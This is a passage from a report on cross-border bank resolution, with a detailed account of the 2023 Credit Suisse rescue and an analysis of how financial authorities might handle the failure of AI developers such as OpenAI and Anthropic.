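Bolton and Oehmke propose planning only for transfers that a regulator would willingly make. In the example with the 80% survival rate, that is $8 billion. Each subsidiary would reduce its short-term debt by the remaining $2 billion and hold loss-absorbing capital in its place. This is a reason for placing internal TLAC in foreign subsidiaries. The right amount depends on how much money the bank may need to move and how much its parts depend on one another. Bolton and Oehmke think a single point of entry suits JPMorgan Chase, whose parts are closely connected, and that multiple points of entry suit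 HSBC and Santander. *Resolution of international banks* adds that a single point of entry in turn encourages banks to centralise, while multiple points of entry encourage them to decentralise.

The model also implies a conflict within resolution planning, because preparations that make a bank easier to break up weaken one of the host authority's reasons not to do so. Regulators have asked banks to make sure that shared services would survive the failure of any one company in the group. If the local subsidiary's computers would keep running after the host seized it, the host would lose little by seizing it.

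The model has limits as a guide to real authorities. Its regulators deal with each other only once, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. They also care nothing about the other country, though Bolton and Oehmke say their results hold as long as regulators value foreign money somewhat less than domestic money. Bolton and Oehmke also assume that governments will not pay one another to cooperate, and point to Europe's long argument over common deposit insurance. Runs in the model begin only when a subsidiary cannot cover its short-term debts, which leaves out panic at a bank that could have paid. The model therefore explains which banks a host would be tempted to ring-fence, but cannot predict how often hosts will do it.

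### Giving the host reasons to wait

Internal TLAC gives a host authority money it does not have to ask for. A locally incorporated subsidiary has a similar effect because, unlike a branch, it has its own capital, and the host authority has powers over it, such as the one the Bank of England used to sell Silicon Valley Bank UK. The drawback, as the earlier example of three subsidiaries showed, is that the parent has a smaller reserve for whichever subsidiary needs it.

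Other preparations aim to show each authority how the others would behave. In 2021 several groups were writing playbooks that list who takes each decision, what information they need, when the authorities make an announcement, and which of them would lend to the bank. Most groups had not yet tested theirs. The FSB also describes workshops on particular problems. In 2019 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, held one on whether a bank's spare cash could move between its companies and between countries. The next year it used an invented crisis to discuss when a subsidiary's internal TLAC should absorb losses. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC held two workshops in 2019 for the groups of all the American G-SIBs, where they explained to the host authorities how an American resolution works and who decides what, and the host authorities described their own planning.

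Less is public about exercises among senior officials. American and British officials held one in October 2014 on the failure of a large bank, and euro-area officials later joined them, but they announced little beyond who attended. In January 2026 the FSB reported that some authorities had run cross-border simulations together to improve communication in a crisis. It did not name them or publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these exercises made an official choose between sending money abroad and keeping it for local creditors.

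The closest real test was Credit Suisse. Its host authorities confirmed to the Financial Stability Board that they had been ready to support a single-point-of-entry resolution, but the Swiss authorities chose another course, so the hosts never had to act on that commitment.

### Countries outside the group

A country's place in a crisis management group depends on how much the bank's business there matters to the bank's resolution, not on how much the bank matters to the country. Suppose a bank with $1,000 billion of assets has $8 billion of them in a small country, where it holds a quarter of all deposits. The home authority may leave the country out because the local business is less than 1% of the group, even though the bank's failure would be a national emergency there.

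The Key Attributes allow crisis management groups to leave out some host authorities, as the BIS notes, and require these groups only for global systemically important banks. Other international banks may not have one, and Silicon Valley Bank did not. The FSB (2014) explained that groups are generally small so that they can work and make decisions efficiently. A larger group also raises the risk of a leak, which could start a run.

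The FSB (2015) issued guidance meant to give host authorities outside a bank's crisis management group the information they need. The home and host authorities jointly assess whether the bank is systemically important in the host country, which helps identify the countries the home authority needs to inform. By 2021, the home authorities of at least five of the about thirty G-SIBs had made arrangements with such hosts, including regional panels, written understandings and regular calls.

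In 2023 communication inside crisis management groups generally worked well, but host authorities outside them had trouble getting the right information in time. The FSB then surveyed authorities on how they had used its 2015 guidance and published the findings in January 2026. Respondents found the guidance mostly adequate, but few hosts had used the joint assessment. Home authorities generally welcomed the assessments that hosts did share. The FSB drew on the experience of its members, which are mostly large economies, so the findings may understate the difficulties small economies face.

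The survey produced six further reasons why a host might need information. The first is its time zone, because a resolution announced on Sunday evening in Europe reaches markets in Asia and the Pacific first, and officials there have to answer questions about a decision they had no part in. The second is that the home authority's plan may need something from the host, such as legal recognition of a bail-in. The others are the way the local business is set up, since a branch may be hit especially hard; how close the country is to the home country or to the bank's critical operations; the bank's membership of local payment and clearing systems; and any shares or bonds it has sold in the local market.

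Some home authorities admit excluded hosts to the CMG as observers, and a few use a larger outer group or a regional one. But members may speak less openly about a bank's weaknesses when more people are listening. Hosts also found it useful when authorities published their general approach to resolution, as the Bank of England and the FDIC have done, because hosts could then limit their questions in a crisis to what was new. The FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2026) adds a note on communicating with excluded hosts, based on the experience of 2023. Like the 2015 guidance, it is not binding, so a small host still depends largely on the home authority's goodwill.

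### What the groups depend on

CMGs grew out of existing supervision. Every member country licenses some part of the bank and receives data from it, and home and host supervisors meet in supervisory colleges to discuss the bank's ordinary condition. During the turmoil of 2023, colleges were passing information between countries before the CMGs became active. The FSB's members also found that video meetings worked well during the pandemic largely because many participants already knew and trusted one another. A new group for an industry without supervisors would start without these licences, data and relationships.

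Legal gateways matter because a host authority cannot judge a plan without knowing how much cash the bank has left, and that figure could start a run if it became public. FINMA built a secure online room for sharing documents with members of its crisis management groups, but officials cannot put the figure there if their country's law forbids it. Changing that law can take years, so authorities need to find such legal gaps long before a crisis.

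Membership has to stay small for the same reason. Keeping it small is easier in banking than it might be elsewhere, because a bank's important companies are usually in a few financial centres, so a small group can include the authorities with power over most of its assets. Small membership does, however, disadvantage the countries left out.

Shared interests are the hardest condition to create. All members of a CMG want the bank's critical functions to continue, because an abrupt stop would hurt their own economies, but they differ over who should bear the losses. Careful preparation can help when each authority would cooperate if it trusted the others, as in the second table above. When an authority would gain by seizing assets even from a partner it trusts, only changing its incentives will help, for example by placing money in the host country beforehand or making a credible threat of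 retaliation.

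## Credit Suisse in 2023, a prepared plan that was not used

Credit Suisse was the smaller of Switzerland's two global banks. By March 2023 it had more than enough debt for a bail-in, and its crisis management group had spent months preparing one. Instead, the Swiss government arranged its sale to the other bank, UBS, over a weekend. This case bears most directly on the third premise, that authorities will use their powers when other options are available.

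### From the October run to the last weekend

Credit Suisse's troubles had built up over years. *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a report by the Expert Group on Banking Stability to the Swiss finance ministry, lists scandals, flawed strategies, poor profits and many changes of management. UBS had needed a bailout in 2008 because it lost money on American mortgage securities, whereas Credit Suisse still had plenty of capital when it failed, but its customers no longer trusted its managers.

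In early October 2022 rumours about Credit Suisse's solvency spread on social media, and wealthy clients and foreign counterparties withdrew 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day at the peak. The franc was then worth slightly more than a dollar. The bank held CHF 230 billion of cash and assets it could sell easily, which would have lasted 15 to 19 days at that pace. The Financial Stability Board reports that the bank got through October without emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank (SNB), the country's central bank.

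FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had told the bank that summer to get ready to sell parts of its business, and later the whole bank, in case of a crisis (FINMA 2023). FINMA also began preparing a resolution, and in October it brought the crisis management group into this work. In November it invited two American authorities to join the group: the New York State Department of Financial Services, which has authority over the bank's New York branch, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules would apply to a bail-in because American investors held some of the bonds. The SEC took some time to join because its commissioners first had to agree to the group's terms.

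The bank's position improved until the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual accounts. On Wednesday 15 March a large shareholder publicly ruled out investing more, and withdrawals started again. That day the bank asked the SNB for emergency loans and arranged to borrow up to CHF 50 billion. That evening the SNB and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the SNB would lend to it if necessary.

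The bank could use less of its reserve than its accounts suggested. The FSI's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements' training institute, explains that payments during the day and other operating needs took up a significant portion of it. In 2023 liquid assets also got stuck in one company in a group while another ran short. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA had judged that Credit Suisse could not continue without intervention.

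### The resolution FINMA had ready

Under the plan, FINMA would have used a single point of entry at the parent company. It would have cancelled the shares, written off about CHF 16 billion of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds and converted all CHF 57 billion of bail-in bonds into new shares. AT1 bonds are risky debt that regulators count as capital. The bank can skip interest payments on them, and the contract can require it to write them off or convert them into shares if it gets into serious trouble.

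The write-off and conversion would have added about CHF 73 billion to the bank's equity. FINMA valued the bank twice, in November and in March, and expected it to reopen on Monday 20 March with ordinary equity of about 44% of risk-weighted assets, compared with an international minimum of 4.5%. Converting only some of the bonds might have been enough to reopen the bank. But if the bank then failed to rebuild its business, the new capital could have run out, leaving bankruptcy as the only option.

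FINMA would also have appointed new managers, and the SNB would have provided a government-guaranteed credit line of CHF 100 billion. As far as the authorities knew, no retail investors held the bail-in bonds, so the conversion would not have directly affected households.

The foreign authorities needed to know exactly what they would be asked to recognise, so FINMA gave them English translations of its German drafts as it wrote them. On the morning of Saturday 18 March it sent them near-final documents. FINMA at first needed seven to ten days to prepare for a resolution, but cut this to five. The valuations were possible because Credit Suisse had learned to produce mid-month accounts within about five days.

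### What the government did instead

The Swiss authorities had considered nationalising the bank but rejected the idea early. On Sunday 19 March, UBS and Credit Suisse agreed to a merger that would give Credit Suisse's shareholders CHF 3 billion in UBS shares. The government suspended both banks' shareholder votes by emergency decree. In 2008 the British supervisor had refused to waive such a vote for Barclays, which might otherwise have bought Lehman.

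The government also promised to cover part of UBS's losses on certain Credit Suisse assets. UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion, the government the next CHF 9 billion, and UBS any losses above CHF 14 billion.

The SNB's credit lines for the two banks totaled up to CHF 250 billion, including the CHF 50 billion from Wednesday. Another CHF 100 billion had no collateral, but the SNB would have ranked ahead of other creditors in a bankruptcy. The government guaranteed the last CHF 100 billion. According to the Financial Stability Board, central banks usually demand more protection for emergency loans.

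FINMA then ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds. Investors had valued them at about CHF 5 billion on the Friday, less than a third of their face value. In a liquidation, shareholders lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders got CHF 3 billion and the AT1 holders got nothing. The Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Single Resolution Board made statements to reassure AT1 investors.

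| | Prepared resolution | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Nothing | CHF 3 billion in UBS shares |
| AT1 holders (CHF 16 billion) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bail-in bondholders (CHF 57 billion) | New shares in Credit Suisse | Keep their bonds |
| State's exposure | Guarantee on up to CHF 100 billion of SNB loans | The same, plus up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses |
| Owner on Monday | The former bondholders | Existing shareholders, until UBS takes over in June |

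By the end of May, Credit Suisse had repaid its government-guaranteed loans. The merger closed on 12 June, after UBS registered its new shares with the SEC. On 11 August UBS gave up the loss guarantee, and the government made about CHF 200 million overall from fees on its guarantees.

### Fear of contagion

Thomas Jordan, then chairman of the SNB, said a few days after the rescue that a resolution "could have become the trigger for a global financial crisis". The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also spoke of serious economic damage in Switzerland and abroad.

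A bail-in could have spread trouble in two ways. Bondholders whose debt was converted into shares might have lost enough to be in danger themselves. If their new shares had traded at half of what the bank had owed them, they would have lost about CHF 28 billion. Most were institutions such as pension funds and insurers, which should have spread their investments widely. Investors might also have sold the bail-in bonds of other banks, making it harder and more expensive for those banks to borrow. That risk was greater than usual in March 2023 because several American banks had just failed.

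The Expert Group on Banking Stability interviewed foreign officials and private institutions, most of whom thought the risk of a financial crisis was considerably smaller than the SNB and the finance ministry did. Similarly, 13 large investors told the Financial Stability Board that they had expected a bail-in and thought Credit Suisse's problems were specific to the bank. But these interviews took place in mid-2023, after the markets had calmed down. The foreign officials had also spent months working on the plan and had reason to believe in it, and the Swiss authorities had reason to defend their choice. The Expert Group thought a more pessimistic view was justifiable too.

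The AT1 write-off is some evidence of how investors might have reacted to a resolution. It worried them enough that three authorities issued statements, but it did not start a wider crisis. Part of the complaint was that shareholders had been paid ahead of AT1 holders, which would not have happened in a resolution. But a resolution would also have converted CHF 57 billion of other bonds into equity. The fear of contagion was reasonable, though nobody can now test whether it was right.

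### Whether customers would come back

A bail-in restores a bank's capital, but Credit Suisse was not short of capital. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, said in April 2023 that resolution would have further damaged the bank's reputation, and he doubted that confidence would have returned quickly.

The events of that week support him. On Wednesday the SNB and FINMA publicly vouched for the bank's capital and offered it loans, but by Sunday it was no longer viable. Customers who ignored that assurance might also have ignored a capital ratio of 44%.

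However, customers on Monday would have been dealing with a different bank, with new managers, a restructuring plan and a much larger public credit line. It could have sold the businesses it no longer wanted, and foreign banks could have bid for them. But Credit Suisse would have had to explain these changes to clients before they moved their money. The merger was much simpler to explain, because a strong bank was taking over. Large buyers also reassured depositors at First Republic and at Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary.

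This is the most convincing of the reasons for avoiding resolution, and it would apply to most banks that fail in a run. It does not explain why UBS had to buy the bank outside resolution. FINMA could in principle have taken control of Credit Suisse and sold it to UBS, leaving the shareholders with nothing and perhaps imposing losses on some bondholders. The government would still have needed its decree to override UBS's shareholders. But the Swiss authorities had not planned to sell a whole G-SIB in resolution because they thought such a bank was too large and complex. The Expert Group on Banking Stability suggested that this lack of flexibility may be one reason FINMA did not use its plan.

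### The missing liquidity backstop

Even a well-capitalised bank needs cash when customers withdraw their money. Central banks lend against good collateral, which a bank can run out of. A public liquidity backstop lets the central bank keep lending to a bank in resolution after that, with the government bearing the central bank's risk.

Suppose a bank has just been through a bail-in and has plenty of equity. It has $30 billion in cash, and the central bank will lend it $40 billion against its mortgages and securities. If depositors withdraw $100 billion, the bank is $30 billion short. Its other assets are mostly business loans, which the central bank does not accept as collateral. With a backstop, the central bank lends the $30 billion anyway. The loan ranks ahead of most other debts in a bankruptcy, and the government covers whatever the bank cannot repay. Taxpayers lose money only if the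 bank's assets are worth less than this loan, and the new equity makes that unlikely.

Announcing the backstop also helps, since depositors who know that the bank can pay everyone have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. The backstop should therefore be large and well understood before a crisis. The strict conditions in the Key Attributes are meant partly to stop banks from taking more risk because they expect help. The FSB planned to review its members' backstops in 2026.

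Switzerland had no such arrangement in its ordinary law in March 2023. The government had drafted an amendment to the Banking Act, and FINMA could tell the foreign authorities only that the money would very probably be available. This was a weakness in the plan, but it does not explain the choice of a merger, because the government created the backstop by emergency decree that weekend and used it for the merger. According to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, resolution, nationalisation and merger would all have required large loans from the SNB, state guarantees and emergency law.

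The episode did expose a problem with who decides. FINMA alone had the legal power to start a resolution, but only the SNB could provide the cash, and nobody could order it to. The experts said this gave the SNB a de facto veto, though they found no sign that it had threatened to withhold money in this case. Still, it was the SNB and the finance ministry that stressed the danger of a financial crisis, and FINMA could not easily have gone ahead without them. One of the experts' suggestions was for FINMA to propose a resolution and the finance ministry to decide on it after consulting the SNB.

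### American securities law

American investors held a significant part of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, exchanging those bonds for shares counts as a sale, whatever the bonds' currency or governing law. Every sale of securities has to be registered with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Registration requires a prospectus and audited accounts showing the effects of the bail-in, and nobody could prepare these over a weekend.

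The most likely exemption, in section 3(a)(9) of the Act, requires that the company that issued the bonds also issue the shares, that the shares go only to existing bondholders, and that nobody be paid to persuade them to accept. FINMA's plan could meet these conditions because the parent company would have issued the new shares. But the SEC does not confirm an exemption in advance, so the bank had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. American anti-fraud rules would have applied even with an exemption, and the SEC's staff thought the bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures in two days.

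After months of work with the SEC, FINMA was reasonably confident that the bail-in would qualify. But no G-SIB had gone through one, so a court might have disagreed. The Expert Group on Banking Stability noted that nearly every G-SIB would face the same problem, and that Japanese law might raise similar ones.

UBS also had to comply with American securities law, but it had almost three months to do so. A closed-bank bail-in would also have given the authorities more time before they had to issue shares to the bondholders. American G-SIBs plan for this kind of bail-in. FINMA had the legal power to use it but, like the Single Resolution Board, had prepared an open-bank bail-in. The legal obstacle therefore resulted partly from an earlier planning choice. That obstacle is among the problems before the FSB's task force on cross-border bail-in.

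### The official reviews

The Financial Stability Board concluded in October 2023 that its framework was sound, because the framework had given the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative" to the merger. It found no material obstacles to resolution remaining by that weekend. It accepted that the merger had protected Credit Suisse's foreign businesses and calmed the markets, but pointed out that the merger had exposed taxpayers to a possible loss and that losses had not followed the legal order of priority.

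The FSB had designed the framework, and it prepared the review with the authorities it was reviewing. The foreign authorities' assurances that they would have cooperated are also weaker evidence than actual cooperation would have been. The review gives good reason to think that FINMA could have started the bail-in on Sunday night, but less reason to think that Credit Suisse would have kept its customers afterwards.

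The Expert Group on Banking Stability was less satisfied. It left open whether the plan could have worked or whether the authorities had privately considered it unrealistic. By September 2023 the finance ministry, the SNB and FINMA had not jointly explained their choice in public, and the experts could not tell who had made the decision. Foreign supervisors had been surprised, and some had lost confidence that Switzerland would carry out a resolution of UBS. Keller-Sutter had made this worse shortly after the rescue with a newspaper interview that readers abroad took to mean the global resolution rules did not work.

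A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024. According to INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency professionals, it blamed years of mismanagement at the bank, criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements and found that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis. The inquiry thus accepted the government's main reason for the merger, although nobody can know what would have happened in a resolution.

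FINMA gave Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning in a review of the period before the rescue that covered the five most important Swiss banks, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). The marks reflected the bank's preparations and were not evidence of whether the authorities would want to use them.

### The AT1 bondholders in court

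On 19 March 2023 the government added an article to its emergency ordinance that allowed FINMA to order the AT1 write-off. About 3,000 investors appealed, in some 360 cases, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court. In October 2025 the court revoked FINMA's order. It found that the bonds' contracts did not allow the write-off in these circumstances and that the rules FINMA had cited were too vague or unconstitutional, according to Investing.com's *Credit Suisse AT1 write-off order revoked by Swiss court* (2025). Two years earlier, the Financial Stability Board had described the write-off as the contractual result of the public support.

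The court has not yet decided whether the bondholders should get anything back. It has suspended the other cases until the Federal Supreme Court rules on this one (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). FINMA and UBS have both appealed, and the case was still pending in late October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) found that a final defeat could cost UBS either billions or nothing.

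The government has done better in other cases. In July 2026 an American appeals court dismissed a claim of about $370 million by AT1 investors, ruling that Switzerland was immune because it had acted as a regulator, according to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, according to the law firm Prager Dreifuss's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026). Japanese investors have a separate claim before an international arbitration centre.

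The Supreme Court also ruled that the finance ministry was entitled to cancel or cut bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at* reports that the judges relied on existing banking law and the amount of state aid. The AT1 case depends on the wording of the bonds and a rule written that weekend, so the bonus ruling is a poor guide to its outcome.

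These disputes weaken the argument that the merger was legally safer. Investors would probably have sued over a bail-in too. But if FINMA had used its resolution powers, a Swiss court could have awarded creditors compensation but not reversed the resolution. FINMA wrote off the AT1 bonds outside resolution, and a court has revoked the write-off order.

### The dispute over UBS's capital

The Swiss government responded with stricter rules for UBS, and the most disputed one concerns how much equity the parent bank must hold against its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent bank values a foreign subsidiary at $50 billion and paid for half of it with equity and half with debt. If the subsidiary's value falls by $35 billion, the loss uses up that $25 billion of equity and takes another $10 billion from the equity that supports the rest of the bank. If equity had paid for 90%, or $45 billion,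 it would have covered the whole loss. A parent with that much equity behind its foreign businesses can sell or shrink them in a crisis without endangering the bank at home.

The government wanted UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with ordinary equity. On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90% instead, according to APA's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). A lower-house committee backed the same level by 13 to 12 on 24 November. Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS* puts the extra capital at $16 billion, while Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentsausschuss fordert dickere UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026) gives $18 billion for all the new rules.

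The full lower house was due to vote in December 2026, and any change would send the bill back to the upper house and delay a decision into 2027. UBS says the rule would hurt its competitiveness and is studying whether to move its headquarters abroad. If UBS moved, a regulator in another country would become its home authority and would need its own plan and crisis management group for the bank.

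### Whether authorities will use a plan

The third premise failed in the only case that has tested it for a G-SIB, although the powers, the debt and the plan were all in place. FINMA maintains that it would have carried out the resolution that Sunday if the merger talks had failed, which is believable because the order was nearly complete. But FINMA also regards resolution as a last resort, for use only if nothing else would stabilise the bank equally well. On that view, authorities will use a resolution plan when they have no easier option.

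The preparation still helped the merger. The government could produce a liquidity backstop in a weekend because officials had already designed it. FINMA had recent valuations and figures on the bank's cash, the bank had simplified its corporate structure, and the foreign authorities knew about both options. In FINMA's report on the five banks, quoted by Swissinfo, Angehrn says the authorities had choices that did not exist ten years earlier. The plan probably also gave FINMA more leverage over Credit Suisse's directors, because the bank's shareholders would have received nothing in a resolution.

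The merger depended on a buyer that was strong enough to reassure customers and subject to Swiss law, so that the government could override its shareholders. If UBS failed, no other Swiss bank could take it over, and a full bail-in would convert about CHF 100 billion of bonds, nearly twice the amount at Credit Suisse. The authorities would have fewer alternatives to resolution, but the reasons they gave in 2023 for avoiding it would be stronger.

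Foreign authorities will remember that Switzerland did not use its plan, even though the merger did them no harm. Credit Suisse's businesses in London and New York stayed open. A host authority leaves cash with a foreign bank partly because it expects the home authority to carry out the plan they have rehearsed. If it doubts this, it has more reason to seize the local assets early, which could make a single-point-of-entry resolution of UBS impossible even if the Swiss authorities wanted one.

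## If an AI developer runs out of money

A bank can fail within two days because its depositors can all demand their money at once. An AI developer owes its customers very little, so when they leave, it loses future sales and fails later, when its cash runs out and nobody will invest more. An authority would usually have months of warning if it could see the developer's accounts.

OpenAI relies on new investors much more than Anthropic does. It was on track to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The Russian trade site Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that may reach $20 billion. At the 2026 rate, $20 billion would last just over five months. Anthropic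 had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised more when it went public in November.

OpenAI is a private company, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and investor presentations. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion. The Financial Times put it at $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. An authority with no better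 information than this could not tell when the company had stopped being viable.

### Would a developer make the G-SIB list?

The two companies are about the same size by most measures, but their losses differ greatly.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
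| Future spending, mostly on compute | $856 billion planned | $895 billion committed |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.1 trillion at the offer price |

OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and its July presentation to them put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Anthropic's draft prospectus put its spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of which it would owe whether or not it used the capacity, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The amended filing of 2 November raised the total to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. Arrangements with no fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

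Anthropic's commitments exceed the $639 billion of assets that Lehman held in May 2008, but the comparison overstates the danger. Lehman's creditors had already handed over their money, whereas Anthropic has mostly promised to pay for computing it has yet to receive. If it failed, Google and Amazon would keep the computers and lose a customer.

AI developers would score high on interconnection. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. Several of these companies also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so if it failed they would lose an investment and a customer at once.

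The Basel method measures complexity mainly through derivatives and hard-to-value assets, and an AI developer has few of either. Most of Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, because the notes rose in value with the company. A liquidator's difficulties would come instead from the overlapping roles of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose incentives Anthropic warns "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

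A bank's cross-border activity is measured by what it owes and is owed abroad. Anthropic would score low on this measure because its largest commitments are to American companies. But the measure leaves out users. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. Foreign governments have also signed up to an OpenAI programme that offers them software and data centres, according to Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*.

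Substitutability is the hardest criterion to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar services and have several competitors, so each could in principle replace the other, but in practice this depends on how customers use the model and whether competitors have spare computing capacity. A list of systemically important developers would therefore need its own indicators, because those for banks would measure the money at risk but not people's reliance on the service.

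### The dispute over a government backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Many people took this as a hint that the government would step in if the company ran short of money. At the time, OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected $13 billion of revenue that year, according to Cafetech in English's *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?*. Friar quickly said she had misspoken. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Leicht reports that Sacks argued the country needs AI but doesn't need OpenAI in particular.

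Leicht doubts that OpenAI was seriously planning for a rescue. He thinks the company benefits from the impression that one would come, because lenders and foreign partners worry less. He also gives reasons why Washington might refuse. It rescued the carmakers in 2009 largely to save jobs in politically important states, and Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. AI developers employ few people; Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The strategic argument for a rescue is stronger, but it would lose force if the company had failed for lack of demand.

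Another reply is that the large technology companies among OpenAI's creditors would lose money if it failed but would not go bankrupt, because most such companies have little debt. Banks in 2008 had much more. According to the economist Gary Smith, quoted by the website Mind Matters, commercial banks had assets of more than ten times their equity, and investment banks 30 to 40 times. At 40 times, a 2.5% fall in the value of the assets leaves nothing for the shareholders.

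This is a good answer for Google or Microsoft, but it is weaker for companies that have borrowed to build for OpenAI. In November, Fortune (2025) repeated a Financial Times count of $96 billion in completed and planned borrowing: $30 billion borrowed by SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave, $28 billion in loans to Blue Owl Capital and Crusoe, and $38 billion still under negotiation. Oracle's debt was about five times its equity, according to the investor Tunguz. An analysis from the Chicago Booth business school found that the situation was not a repeat of 2008, but that much of the risk sits outside the big companies' accounts. A pension fund that owns technology shares, a stake in a data-centre fund and private loans might think it is diversified, even though all three depend on demand for AI.

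Leicht and Daleep Singh, an economist at the investment firm PGIM, disagree about what a failure would do to these lenders. Leicht argues that other companies would take over the data centres, unlike a failed carmaker's plants. Singh told Axios that the chips are collateral for billions of dollars of loans, and that their value would fall with demand. Both can be right, because a lender can lose money on chips that stay in use. If it has lent $8 billion against chips worth $10 billion and their price falls by 40%, selling them will leave it $2 billion short.

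A government's promise in a calm year not to bail out an AI developer is weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis. In 2023 Swiss law did not provide for public loans to a bank in resolution, and the government created them by decree over a weekend. If officials believed that a developer's failure would bring down its lenders, they would probably reconsider their promise, and they would do better if they had already prepared an alternative to a bailout.

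### Which services could be critical functions

A critical function is a service that others could not quickly replace and whose sudden loss would harm third parties. Few of a developer's services obviously meet both conditions. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Service | Time to replace it | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the public | Minutes | No |
| Help with writing software | Days | Only if rivals lack capacity |
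| Model built into a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's systems | Weeks or months, because the user has to test the new one | Possibly |

Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but leaving may be harder in practice because they increasingly rely on the service. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) calculates that by September 2026, customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier.

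Computing capacity is a further limit, because a failed developer's customers would all move to its rivals at once. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 it ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A rival that short of capacity could not take on another company's customers in a weekend. The failed developer's rented chips would become available, but the cloud companies would need time to reassign them, and the rival's model would have to run on that make of chip.

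Financial regulators already make the firms they supervise prepare for the loss of an AI supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby 2026) describes the British rules. Banks and insurers must identify their important business services, decide how much disruption each could tolerate, map what each depends on, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The rules treat an AI model that supports such a service like any other technology. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. It also requires contracts with technology suppliers to state how a client would get its data back if the supplier became insolvent.

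Britain also has powers over the suppliers. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two financial regulators published the rules for designated suppliers in November 2024. The rules require a supplier to plan for the end of its services, including how clients would move to another provider. Shelby notes that commentators expect the Treasury to designate large AI and cloud companies.

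These rules are the closest equivalent of resolution planning for an AI developer, but they cover only services to financial firms, and no regulator could use them to run a bankrupt supplier. Shelby also argues that many firms never connect checking models for fairness and accuracy with planning for breakdowns, because different people usually do the two jobs.

Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which an AI model keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse. An administrator running a failed developer on a tight budget could halve the computing bill by replacing the main model with a smaller one, and the service would still pass every availability test. Continuity therefore has to mean keeping the same model, or switching only to one that users have agreed to and tested.

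### What a bankruptcy court would do

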